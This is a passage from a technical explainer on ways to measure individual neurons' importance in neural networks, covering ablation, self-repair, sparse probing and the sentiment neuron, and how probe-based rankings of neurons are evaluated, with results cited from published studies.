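A Shapley value can't be used to tell why a neuron got its score. A neuron that always adds 1/3 to the output, whatever the others do, has the same value as a neuron in the two-of-three network, although only the first changes the output when removed alone. The second shortcut also means that the estimates describe networks missing up to about a tenth of their filters. Anyone using them to explain the intact network has to assume that its neurons play similar roles there.

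### Removing many neurons in a fixed order

Cumulative ablation takes much less computation. A researcher ranks the neurons by a score, removes them in that order without putting any back, and tracks how the accuracy falls. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) chose this method because removing single neurons often had a negligible effect in networks with many neurons to spare. They also cited an experiment by Meyes and colleagues on a network that recognises handwritten digits, where removing a pair of neurons often did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

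Amjad and colleagues trained small, fully connected networks on images of digits, clothing and everyday objects, and averaged their results over 35 to 50 copies of each network. They ranked neurons by several scores, including mutual information, which measures how much knowing a neuron's activation helps predict the class.

When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the neurons of a digit network together, removing the least informative ones did more damage than removing neurons at random. Most of those neurons were in the first layer. Individually they carried little information about the class, but the second layer built its more specific features from them. When each layer was ranked separately, removing the least informative neurons generally did less damage than random removal in networks with ReLUs. The negative relationship between information and importance that Morcos and colleagues reported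 may therefore come largely from mixing layers. The pattern was less clear in networks with another nonlinear function or with batch normalisation, a common training technique.

Redundancy also differed between layers in the network for everyday objects (CIFAR-10). In its third hidden layer, about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, while removing all the others in the layer had a negligible effect, so the 70 were both necessary and sufficient for that layer.

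In the fourth hidden layer, which has 500 neurons, a set of 100 was sufficient for full accuracy, but Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons before the network lost its ability to classify. The set of 100 is one of several subsets that work. Inspecting it could be enough to explain how the layer represents classes, but disabling the layer would require removing many more neurons.

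Cumulative ablation is only as reliable as the ranking it starts from. Amjad and colleagues point out that two neurons with identical activations both get a high mutual-information score, even though the network needs only one of them. Single ablation, by contrast, can give both a score of zero. Mutual-information scores can also be too low when the class depends on whether exactly one of two neurons is active. Neither activation predicts the class by itself, so both neurons can score zero, although a network that relies on the pair would fail if either were removed.

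### Compensation by later layers

Removing one neuron from a redundant set doesn't change how the others behave. A further complication in language models is that some later components change their output when an earlier one is missing, which restores part of what the model lost. Researchers call this self-repair. It happens within a single forward pass, with no change to the weights, because later layers compute their outputs from the residual stream, which the ablation has changed.

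McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a model with seven billion weights, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a given athlete plays. They measured each layer's importance in two ways:

- The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else unchanged.
- The total effect is how much that logit changes when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let all later layers respond.

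McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. To find out why, they measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after the ablation. In their examples, one later attention layer raised the top answer's logit more after the ablation than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less.

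These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. So removing a middle layer that added 1 to the answer's logit would lower that logit by only about 0.3. The model compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout was why models learn to compensate.

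Removing a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead removed single attention heads and measured the effect on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the gap between the actual change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

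Part of the effect has a simple arithmetical cause. Before computing the logits, a language model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, and every remaining contribution grows. If S is the size before the ablation and S′ the size after it, then for a head in the last layer:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

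Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, and a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling might account for 30% of self-repair. They attributed another part to small sets of MLP neurons that normally oppose a head's output and do so less when the head is removed. These neurons differed from prompt to prompt.

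More recent work suggests that "repair" may be the wrong word. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false version that differed in one fact. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they found a single neuron in layer 18 that had a large influence on the verdict. They set its activation to several values between those it takes on the true statement and on the false version. At each value, they measured how much certain later neurons and similar units contributed to the right answer. They did the same in the other three models, where a pair of neurons had this role.

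Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions of later units changed almost linearly as the earlier signal weakened. The contribution of a backup unit that switched on only after a loss would have stayed level at first and then risen. Of the 81 later units across the four models, 68 changed reliably with the strength of the earlier signal, with 52 opposing it and 16 reinforcing it. The 52 already opposed the signal in the intact model, so weakening the signal also weakened their opposition.

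This account fits the late MLP layers whose effect McGrath and colleagues saw weaken. But Ahmad and colleagues chose their units because they promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, and their main experiments cover only one kind of question, so the proportion of opposing units may well differ elsewhere. They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The intervention may explain the difference, because replacing an activation with its value on another statement need not shrink the residual stream.

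Compensation and redundancy can also describe the same mechanism. A network could compute the two-of-three rule using two later ReLU neurons. One outputs the number of early neurons firing minus 1, the other outputs that number minus 2, and the network subtracts the second output from the first. With all three early neurons firing, the result is 2 − 1 = 1. With one removed, it is 1 − 0 = 1. The removed neuron looks redundant because the result doesn't change, but the result stays the same because the drop in the second ReLU neuron's output compensates for the drop in the first's.

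Networks don't always recover from an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* reports large total effects from removing early layers, even though those layers have almost no direct effect on the answer. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found that models that make predictions from tables of data sometimes recovered in later layers after a layer was skipped, but one of the models typically didn't recover from changes to its early layers. A low score is therefore more likely to be due to compensation in the middle and later layers than in the early ones. Most of the evidence also concerns whole layers and attention heads, which disturb a network much more when removed than a typical MLP neuron does.

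### Effects too small to measure

A more basic difficulty is that the effect of removing one neuron may be smaller than the error in measuring it. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested this on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights and 250,880 MLP neurons. Mishra measured how ablations changed the model's loss on the reasoning it writes out before answering grade-school maths problems.

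Removing a single neuron had a median effect of 0.000024 on the loss. To find the smallest effect the set-up could detect, Mishra applied a sham disturbance about the size of a rounding error, which changed the loss by around 0.0001. The median neuron's effect was about a quarter of that, too small for the set-up to detect.

Mishra also computed the scores separately on two halves of the data and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The correlation between the two halves was 0.059 for single neurons. For groups of neurons, it was −0.366 with three neurons per group, 0.367 with 30 and 0.781 with 100, and it stayed above 0.8 for larger groups. Since the scores from both halves measure the same thing, the negative value probably reflects how unstable these correlations are for small groups, not a real property of the model.

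Finally, Mishra took 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared the effect of ablating each group with the sum of the effects of ablating its neurons one at a time. Ablating the whole group raised the loss in 45 of the 50 cases. The individual effects summed to a decrease in loss for all 50 groups, so the sum had the wrong sign in those 45 cases. The group effect was typically about a tenth the size of the sum.

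In Mishra's results, the sum of the single-neuron effects is about ten times larger than the group effect and usually has the opposite sign, so additivity fails. Mishra concludes that the single effects cancel out, which doesn't describe this result very well. If positive and negative effects within a group cancelled, their sum would be close to zero, and additivity could still hold. The cause of the failure may lie in the measurement. Suppose rounding made the loss of every ablated run 0.00002 too low compared with the intact run. The sum of 100 single effects would include this error 100 times, for a total of 0.002, while the group effect would include it once. A shared error of this kind would also explain why all 50 sums were negative, since independent errors would have given a mixture of signs.

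Mishra doesn't explain how the 50 groups were drawn, and groups of neurons from one layer, or with similar scores, could behave differently from random ones. The section on groups describes the effects as ablations, but elsewhere Mishra reports scoring neurons with attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of ablation. That estimate had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with true ablation and didn't pass Mishra's own check for individual neurons. The work is also a single-author preprint, with neuron results from one family of small models. The measurement floor and the poor agreement between halves are good reasons to distrust a complete ranking of single neurons, but the evidence that neurons' effects cancel is weak.

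In another of Mishra's experiments, the importance scores were more useful for drawing up a shortlist. Removing the 1% of neurons with the highest scores raised the loss by 0.70, while removing random groups of various sizes raised it by between 0.007 and 0.085. The scores therefore identified a set that mattered, even though the order of individual neurons was mostly noise. This may be because a rank correlation over all neurons mainly reflects the many with negligible effects, which can change places at random without affecting the top of the list.

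Some individual neurons also have effects far above any such floor. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced the layer-18 neuron's activation with its activation on the opposite statement, the model's preference for the right verdict fell by 52.7%. This was a counterfactual ablation, so it overstates the effect of removal. The measurement also concerned one word, where a neuron's effect is much easier to see than in the loss over a long passage of reasoning. Still, the result shows that single-neuron scores can be informative when the question is narrow.

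### Interpreting a near-zero score

A near-zero score shows that the rest of the network could produce nearly the same output without the neuron, for the inputs, metric and replacement value in the test. This is enough if the goal is to delete that one neuron. It doesn't justify deleting a thousand neurons that each scored near zero, because they may include every member of a redundant set. A near-zero score also doesn't show that the neuron had no part in producing the original output.

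To find out why a neuron's score is low, a researcher can first repeat the measurement on a second set of inputs and compare its size with the effect of a sham disturbance. The next step is to look at individual inputs, because opposite effects may have cancelled out in the average. If the score is low on each input as well, comparing the neuron's direct effect with its total effect can reveal whether the rest of the network compensates for its removal. For example, if a neuron directly raises the logit by 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.1, changes elsewhere in the network offset the other 0.4.

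Redundancy is harder to rule out, because the researcher has to guess which neurons to remove together. Neurons with similar activations or output weights are natural candidates, but neurons without these similarities can also substitute for one another. Finding no damage after removing a larger group is stronger evidence against redundancy, although a substitute could still lie outside the group.

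A large score needs much less checking than a small one. If removing one neuron reliably changes the output, with more than one replacement value, the intact network depended on that neuron. Single-neuron ablation is therefore better for finding neurons to inspect than for ruling neurons out.

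## Transfer learning: selecting neurons by what they predict in a new task

Ablation measures how much a network's output depends on a neuron. A researcher may instead want neurons that carry a particular kind of information, such as whether a review is positive or a word is a verb, even though nobody trained the network to report it. Transfer learning reuses what a network learned from one task for another. The researcher shortlists the neurons that prove useful for the new task and inspects those.

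### Three procedures with the same name

To select neurons by transfer learning, researchers usually train a probe on all the neurons in a layer and inspect the neurons with the largest weights. A penalty during training makes the probe sparse by pushing most of its weights to or near zero.

Transfer learning also refers to a way of testing an existing shortlist. A researcher chooses neurons by some other score, trains a probe on those neurons alone, and checks how well it classifies. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with other scores in this way. Good accuracy shows that the chosen neurons carry enough information for the task.

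A third approach is to fine-tune the network, which means continuing its training on the new task, and then look for the neurons that changed most. These may not be the neurons the task relies on. A neuron that already separated positive from negative reviews perfectly would probably change little, so it would be missing from the list. Fine-tuning also produces a different network, and a neuron may not play the same role in both. Sparse probing avoids these problems because it leaves the original network unchanged.

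### Fitting a sparse probe

For a yes-or-no property, the probe is usually a logistic regression. It multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability:

s = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here zᵢ is the activation of neuron i, wᵢ is the weight the probe gives it, and b is a constant. Training chooses the weights and the constant that minimise this quantity:

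classification loss + λ₁ Σ|wᵢ| + λ₂ Σwᵢ²

The classification loss is the one used in the ablation scores, computed on the probe's predictions and summed over the training examples. The researcher sets λ₁ and λ₂, which control how strongly large weights are penalized. The λ₁ term alone gives an L1 (lasso) penalty, the λ₂ term alone gives an L2 (ridge) penalty, and the two together give an elastic net.

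Only the L1 term sets weights to exactly zero. It adds λ₁ to the penalty for each unit a weight moves away from zero, so the weight stays at zero unless using the neuron would reduce the loss by more than that per unit. The L2 term adds almost no penalty for very small weights, so it shrinks weights without making them zero.

The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Collect examples with known labels and set some aside for testing.
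2. Run the fixed network on every example and record the neurons' activations.
3. Put the activations on a common scale.
4. Fit the penalised probe, choosing λ₁ and λ₂ by accuracy on examples outside the training and test sets.
5. Rank the neurons by the absolute value of their weights.
6. For several values of k, such as 1, 5, 20 and 100, fit a new probe that uses only the top k neurons.
7. Measure each new probe on the test examples and plot accuracy against k.

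The refit in step 6 is necessary because the penalty shrinks the weights of the neurons it keeps, and because the original weights were fitted with the other neurons included. If the curve rises quickly and then flattens, a few neurons carry most of the information that the probe can use.

Probing needs far less computation than ablation because the network runs only once per example, however many neurons it has. For 1,000 prompts, that is 1,000 forward passes, compared with about 459 million to ablate every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B one at a time. Most of the work in probing is labelling the examples and fitting the probe.

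In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues used the elastic net to rank neurons in translation models and language models. A probe without any penalty labelled English words by part of speech with 94.01% accuracy. Setting λ₁ to 0.001 lowered accuracy to 82.80%, while setting λ₂ to 0.001 lowered it only to 93.71%. They chose 0.00001 for both, which kept accuracy at 93.40%. A stronger L1 penalty would have shortened the list of neurons, but the list would have come from a noticeably less accurate probe.

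### Putting activations on a common scale

A neuron's weight in the probe depends on how large its activations are as well as how informative it is. Suppose one neuron outputs either 0 or 100 and another outputs either 0 or 1. To move the sum s by 5, the weight must be 0.05 for the first neuron and 5 for the second. Ranking by weight makes the second neuron look a hundred times more important, although both have the same effect on the answer.

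A penalty distorts the comparison in the opposite direction. Under L1, using the second neuron incurs a hundred times the penalty, so if both neurons carry the same information, the probe will use the first and give the second a weight of zero.

The usual remedy is to standardise each neuron by subtracting its mean activation and dividing by its standard deviation, with both computed on the training examples:

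zᵢ = (activation − mean) / standard deviation

Each weight is then the change in s when the neuron's activation rises by one standard deviation. Rankings based on the difference between a neuron's average activations for two labels need the same treatment, because a neuron with large activations can have a large difference without separating the labels well.

Standardised weights can still understate the effect of a neuron that is rarely active. If a neuron outputs 10 on 1% of examples and 0 on the rest, its standard deviation is about 1, so its standardised activation is close to 10 whenever it fires. With a weight of 0.5, it moves s by about 5 on those examples. A neuron with the same weight that varies evenly around its mean typically moves s by about 0.5. So for a rare property, it helps to look at a neuron's weight multiplied by its activation on the relevant examples.

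### The sentiment neuron

The best-known neuron found by sparse probing tracks whether a review is positive or negative. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model was a recurrent network, which reads text in order and updates an internal state as it goes. It read one byte (roughly one character) at a time, and its state had 4,096 units. Its only task was to predict the next byte, and training took about a month.

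To classify a review, Radford and colleagues ran the model to the end of the text, recorded the final value of each of its 4,096 units, and squeezed these values into the range −1 to 1. They fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to the results. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, this classifier reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system, a combination of 30 models. Trained on a few dozen labelled sentences or fewer, it matched some systems trained on the full dataset.

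Radford and colleagues had noticed that the L1 penalty worked better than L2 when labels were scarce, as one would expect if only a few units were relevant. When they looked at the weights, one unit stood out. On long film reviews from IMDB, its final values formed clearly separated groups for positive and negative reviews. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

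Because the difference was only 0.58 points, Radford and colleagues suggested that the unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment. They also fixed the unit's value while the model generated reviews. The reviews were positive when the value was 1 and negative when it was −1, although some of the negative ones still contained positive sentences.

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested the claim that one unit held nearly all the information. Using the released model, they trained three kinds of probe on four collections of reviews: one on all units, one on all units except the sentiment neuron, and one on the sentiment neuron alone. SST is the Stanford collection, MR contains short film reviews, and CR contains customer reviews. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

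| Units available to the probe | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Without the sentiment neuron, the probe lost at most 0.66 points, and on SST it did very slightly better. The other 4,095 units therefore held nearly all the information the probe needed. The 0.58-point difference didn't reflect this because it measured only what those units add when the sentiment neuron is already available, which excludes any information they share with it.

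Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 100 units at random, trained a probe on them, and repeated this 1,000 times. Most of these probes beat the sentiment neuron on SST. The comparison is uneven, with 100 units against one, but it shows that information about sentiment is spread widely through the model. When they trained a probe on each unit alone, a few others performed nearly as well as the sentiment neuron.

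They removed the sentiment neuron from the probe's inputs and trained a new probe, but left the language model unchanged, so their results don't show that the model could write equally well without the neuron. When Radford and colleagues intervened in the model itself, the neuron clearly influenced the output. It belongs on a shortlist for sentiment, but the model also represents sentiment elsewhere.

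OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, also reported weaker results on long documents and on text that didn't resemble reviews.

More recent work on transformers looks for sentiment in a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many coordinates. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports that one direction captures most of the difference between positive and negative text across several models. Individual neurons still contribute to it. The paper describes a few neurons in GPT-2 small whose output vectors align with this direction much more closely than those of other neurons. One appears to be active on words like "however" when they follow something negative, and another on negative words after a contraction of "not". A probe that only separates positive from negative text could select both neurons without revealing that they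 respond to different constructions.

### How many neurons a property needs

The number of neurons a probe needs varies greatly by property. Dalvi and colleagues counted the neurons that together made up 25% of the total weight for a given label. In their translation models, the count was several dozen each for nouns, verbs and adjectives, but only a couple for the names of months. This fits the difference between open categories, which have many members and gain new ones, and closed categories, which have a short, fixed list. The ten words that most strongly activated one neuron were the names of nine months and "presidential".

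Dalvi and colleagues also refitted their probes on shorter lists of neurons. For English parts of speech in a translation model, accuracy was 93.5% with all neurons, 91.2% with the top 20% and 89.1% with the top 10%. Giving each word its most common label, without looking at the sentence, was 91.6% accurate, which is better than either shortlist. An accuracy curve needs a baseline like this, because without one a shortlist can look better than it is.

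To find very short lists of neurons, Gurnee and colleagues limited each probe to at most k neurons. They tested more than 100 properties in seven models of the Pythia family, with k from 256 down to 1. Trying every set is rarely feasible. A single layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, which can form about 491 billion sets of three.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore started by keeping the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the property. They fitted a probe on these, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, and refitted, repeating this until only k were left. For small k, they could also use an algorithm that finds a set of k neurons and proves that no other set is better. But the proof covers only the neurons that passed the initial filter, so a neuron useful mainly in combination with others may never enter the search.

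They scored most probes with F1 instead of accuracy, because many properties are rare. If 1% of the tokens in a dataset are in French, a probe that always answers "no" is 99% accurate. F1 combines precision, the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A probe that always answers "no" finds no true cases, so it gets no credit. Precision and recall also help interpret a neuron that doesn't quite fit the property. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, one neuron selected for passive verbs was active on all of them but also on neighbouring words, so it had high recall and low precision. Another, selected for verbs in general, had high precision and low recall because it missed several kinds of verb, including passives.

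When a single neuron predicts poorly but several together predict well, there are at least two possible explanations. One is superposition. In an early layer, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that respond to the phrase "social security". Each also responds to many unrelated phrases, so none would be easy to interpret alone, but the sum of their activations separates this phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers tested.

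The other possibility is that the property combines several simpler ones, each with its own neuron. A model might have no neuron for athletes, but separate neurons for footballers, baseball players and so on, each with a clear meaning. A researcher could recognise this arrangement because only one of these neurons would be active for a given athlete. A property such as "living female footballer" is harder to distinguish from superposition, because the neurons for being alive, being female and playing football would all be active together, and superposition also involves several neurons being active at once.

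Larger models needed fewer neurons for a property on average, but not for every property. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model can split a broad property among specialised neurons. For text in capital letters, it could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and people shouting online. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons in the larger model, even though each neuron would be easier to interpret.

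### What the examples teach the probe

A probe learns whatever separates examples labelled "yes" from those labelled "no", which may not be the property the researcher intended. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a probe for politicians. If the "no" examples are random words, few will be about people, so the probe can succeed using neurons that respond to any person. If the dataset contains only the names of politicians and other people, the probe can't separate neurons for politicians from neurons for politics in general. A good dataset would include both non-political people and political text that doesn't name a politician.

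A neuron can score highly on a feature and still respond to other things. One neuron identified the titles of research papers with an F1 above 0.95, but when Gurnee and colleagues counted everything that activated it, paper titles made up less than half. The rest were section titles, which were too rare among the randomly chosen "no" examples to affect the score. Running the neuron on a large amount of ordinary text, as they did, is a simple way to check for this.

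The researcher also has to decide where in the text to record activations. For a property of a whole passage, such as its language, one can average each neuron's activation over all the tokens. The average can hide differences between neurons, because a neuron that responds only to French nouns will have a higher average on French text, just like one that responds to French in general.

Using only the activations at the end of the text also makes a probe sensitive to the final words. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, the accuracy of the probe on all final-state units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. The accuracy of a probe trained on averages over the whole sentence barely changed, going from 88.03% to 89.13%. The averaged probe also spread its large weights over more units, so where activations were recorded affected the accuracy and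 probably also which units would be shortlisted.

Testing on a different source of text can reveal neurons that depend on quirks of the training examples. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, looked for neurons that distinguish AI-written text from human-written text. They studied BERT, which is older and much smaller than current language models, and used "neurons" to mean coordinates of its residual stream rather than MLP neurons. They grouped the AI systems that produced the text into five families, selected neurons using text from four, and tested them on text from the fifth.

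Probes on the selected 91 to 125 neurons scored between 76.3% and 93.7% on the unseen family, while probes on all 9,216 neurons scored between 88.6% and 99.7%. The selected neurons contained information that applied beyond the systems used to choose them. But on three of the five families, their probes scored more than ten points lower than probes on all neurons, so part of what distinguishes each family's writing was in the other neurons.

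### Neurons that share or swap weight

Large weights are an unreliable guide when neurons are correlated. Suppose two neurons always have identical activations, and the best probe needs a total weight of 2 across them. The weights could be 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or any other non-negative pair that sums to 2. Every such pair gives the same predictions and the same L1 penalty, so the choice of which neuron to shortlist is arbitrary.

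The L2 penalty removes the ambiguity, since it is 4 for weights of 2 and 0 but only 2 for weights of 1 and 1. This is why Dalvi and colleagues added an L2 term to the L1 penalty. But sharing the weight can push useful neurons down the ranking. If ten identical neurons share a total weight of 2, each gets 0.2, and all ten can rank below a less informative neuron that has no duplicates.

A probe can also give a large weight to a neuron that carries no information about the property. Suppose one neuron's activation reflects both how positive a review is and how long it is, while another reflects only length, and length is unrelated to sentiment. Subtracting the second activation from the first leaves a cleaner measure of sentiment, so the probe will give the length neuron a large negative weight. An interpreter may then waste time looking for that neuron's connection to sentiment. Training a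 separate probe on each shortlisted neuron reveals the problem, because the length neuron alone would predict sentiment no better than chance.

A probe can leave out neurons that duplicate the ones it selects. To find them, Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the selected neurons from the probe's inputs and fitting it again. If accuracy stays high, the neurons that now have large weights are substitutes, and the researcher can repeat the process until accuracy falls. Donnelly and Roegiest's test without the sentiment neuron was in effect the first round of such a search.

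Refitting the probe on different parts of the data shows which selections depend on chance. Blicharz and Grunwald fitted theirs 15 times for each of six AI systems, using five data splits and three random seeds. They kept only the neurons that had a non-zero weight in at least 12 fits. This left 45 to 62 neurons per system, out of the 91 to 146 that had a non-zero weight in at least one fit. Probes using only these neurons scored 86.5% to 97.2%, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for probes using all 9,216.

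Blicharz and Grunwald measured stability by dividing the number of neurons shared by two lists by the number that appear in either. The averages were between 0.67 and 0.76, compared with less than 0.01 for random lists of the same size. These figures somewhat overstate stability. Each training set used four-fifths of the same data, so the sets shared most of their examples, and Blicharz and Grunwald chose the strength of the penalty partly because it gave stable lists. Entirely separate training sets would be a stricter test.

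Even when selection is stable, a probe may not need the selected neurons. Blicharz and Grunwald took a probe trained on all 9,216 neurons and replaced the selected neurons' values in its inputs with their averages. Accuracy fell by no more than 0.11 points for five of the six AI systems. As with sentiment, the remaining neurons held nearly all the information the probe needed.

### Good probes and poor rankings

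Researchers often judge a ranking of neurons by how accurate a probe is on the top-ranked neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, pointed out that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe, since a strong probe may do well even when the ranking selects the wrong neurons.

They tested this on a multilingual version of BERT, using grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender in nine languages. They examined three layers of the model, for a total of 156 combinations of language, property and layer. They used a linear probe and a Gaussian probe, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to the activations for each label and picks the label whose distribution fits best. They also used each probe to rank the 768 neurons in a layer.

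Antverg and Belinkov added a third ranking, called Probeless, that needs no training. For a property with two labels, it scores each neuron by the absolute difference between its average activations:

Probeless score = |average for label A − average for label B|

They ran both probes on all three rankings in the proper order, then in reverse, and finally on a random order. In almost half of the 156 cases, the proper rankings did better than the random order and the reversed rankings did worse, as expected.

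In the other cases, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random neurons, or neurons from a reversed ranking, than the linear probe did with its own top neurons. At other times the Gaussian probe failed because the activations didn't follow a bell curve, and the linear probe beat it even with a bad ranking. Comparing the methods only by testing each one's ranking with its own probe would have led to the wrong conclusion about which neurons were informative.

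The remedy is to compare rankings using the same probe. When Antverg and Belinkov did this with the linear probe, the Gaussian ranking was better for small sets of neurons and the linear probe's own ranking was better for large ones. The Gaussian method adds one neuron at a time, always the one that helps most, so its first few choices are good, but it can later miss neurons that work well together. This would favour the Gaussian ranking for a shortlist of ten neurons, even though the Gaussian probe was unreliable on some properties.

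### Control tasks and random neurons

A probe can also succeed by memorising words. For example, "the" is nearly always a determiner, so a part-of-speech probe can label it correctly by recognising the word, without using any information about grammar. When there are more neurons than training examples, an unpenalised linear probe can usually fit any labels, but it may fail on words it hasn't seen.

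A control task measures how much memorising a probe can do. The researcher gives each word a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs, so that "dog" might always be A and "run" always B. These labels have no grammatical meaning, and the only way to predict them is to recognise the words. Antverg and Belinkov used this method, which Hewitt and Liang had introduced, and computed

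probe selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and is unrelated to a neuron's class selectivity. If a probe scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task, its selectivity is only 5 points, and memorising could explain most of its success. A probe that scores 93% and 60% is slightly less accurate, but its result is much better evidence that the neurons carry grammatical information.

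Above a certain number of neurons, the linear probe had higher selectivity than the Gaussian probe with every ranking. The Gaussian probe's advantage in accuracy therefore came partly from memorising. It was especially strong on parts of speech, where many common words always take the same label. Limiting the number of neurons also helps with this problem, because a probe on five neurons can memorise little of a vocabulary.

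Control tasks test the probe, but testing the list of neurons requires a random-neuron baseline. The researcher trains the same probe on the same number of neurons, drawn at random from the same layer. Several draws are necessary because a single draw may include an informative neuron by chance.

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, show how high this baseline can be. They trained probes to recognise individual parts of speech from BERT's neurons, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, so that guessing would be right half of the time. Probes on 30 random neurons were right 81% of the time, and probes on 100 random neurons 92%. Probes on the top neurons from the rankings they tested were right between 91% and 95% of the time with 30 neurons, and between 95% and 98% with 100. Short lists are therefore a better test of a ranking,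 because the gap between ranked and random neurons is wider.

### Rankings and tests that share a method

Even with these controls, a test can favour rankings produced in a similar way. Dalvi and colleagues set all but 10% of a trained probe's inputs to zero, without retraining it. For English parts of speech in a translation model, accuracy was 69.8% with the top neurons and 15.8% with the bottom ones. But this same probe had given the bottom neurons their small weights, so it was bound to do badly with them. When Dalvi and colleagues trained new probes on the two sets, accuracy was 89.1% and 80.6%, which reduced the difference from 54 points to 8.5.

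Training a new probe doesn't fully remove the problem, because a ranking based on one linear probe may still suit another. Fan and colleagues proposed judging rankings by how much they agree with one another. They compared several methods, including probes with L1, L2 and elastic-net penalties, the Gaussian method, Probeless, and IoU, which measures the overlap between the tokens that strongly activate a neuron and the tokens that have the property.

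Their simpler measure, average overlap, compares a method's list with every other method's list of the same length. The overlap of two lists is the number of neurons on both divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 50 neurons with 20 in common contain 80 different neurons, so their overlap is 20/80 = 0.25.

The other measure, NeuronVote, also accounts for order. Fan and colleagues add up each neuron's positions in the rankings and sort the neurons by the total to produce a consensus list. A method's score is the overlap between its list and the consensus. The table lists these scores for parts of speech in BERT alongside the accuracy of a new linear probe without a penalty.

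| Ranking | Accuracy, 30 neurons | Accuracy, 100 neurons | Average overlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 probe | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| L1 probe | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Probeless | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| IoU | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Random | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The L2 probe's ranking came first on accuracy, but on NeuronVote it came last among the four methods, apart from random selection. Fan and colleagues interpret the accuracy results as evidence that the test favours rankings based on probes. That is plausible, but the L2 ranking may also have selected sets of neurons that really predict better together. The L1 probe's advantage over Probeless was only one point with 30 neurons and disappeared with 100.

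Probeless had the highest agreement scores of all the methods, with the elastic net close behind at 0.258 and 0.514. This result is useful to anyone who needs a quick shortlist, because Probeless requires only averages. Antverg and Belinkov found that its rankings were usually somewhat worse than the other two for probing, but that the model more often used the neurons Probeless chose.

Agreement between methods is still indirect evidence. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods can outvote the rest, and that a new method that finds good neurons the others missed would get a low score. The first problem could affect their own comparison, since the L1 and elastic-net rankings overlapped by as much as 64%. Probeless works differently from both, so its agreement with them is stronger evidence than their agreement with each other.

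Voting also can't correct mistakes in the examples, because every method learns from the same labels. If a dataset contrasts politicians with random words, all the methods may select neurons that respond to people in general.

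## Conductance: a neuron's share of the change in output along a path

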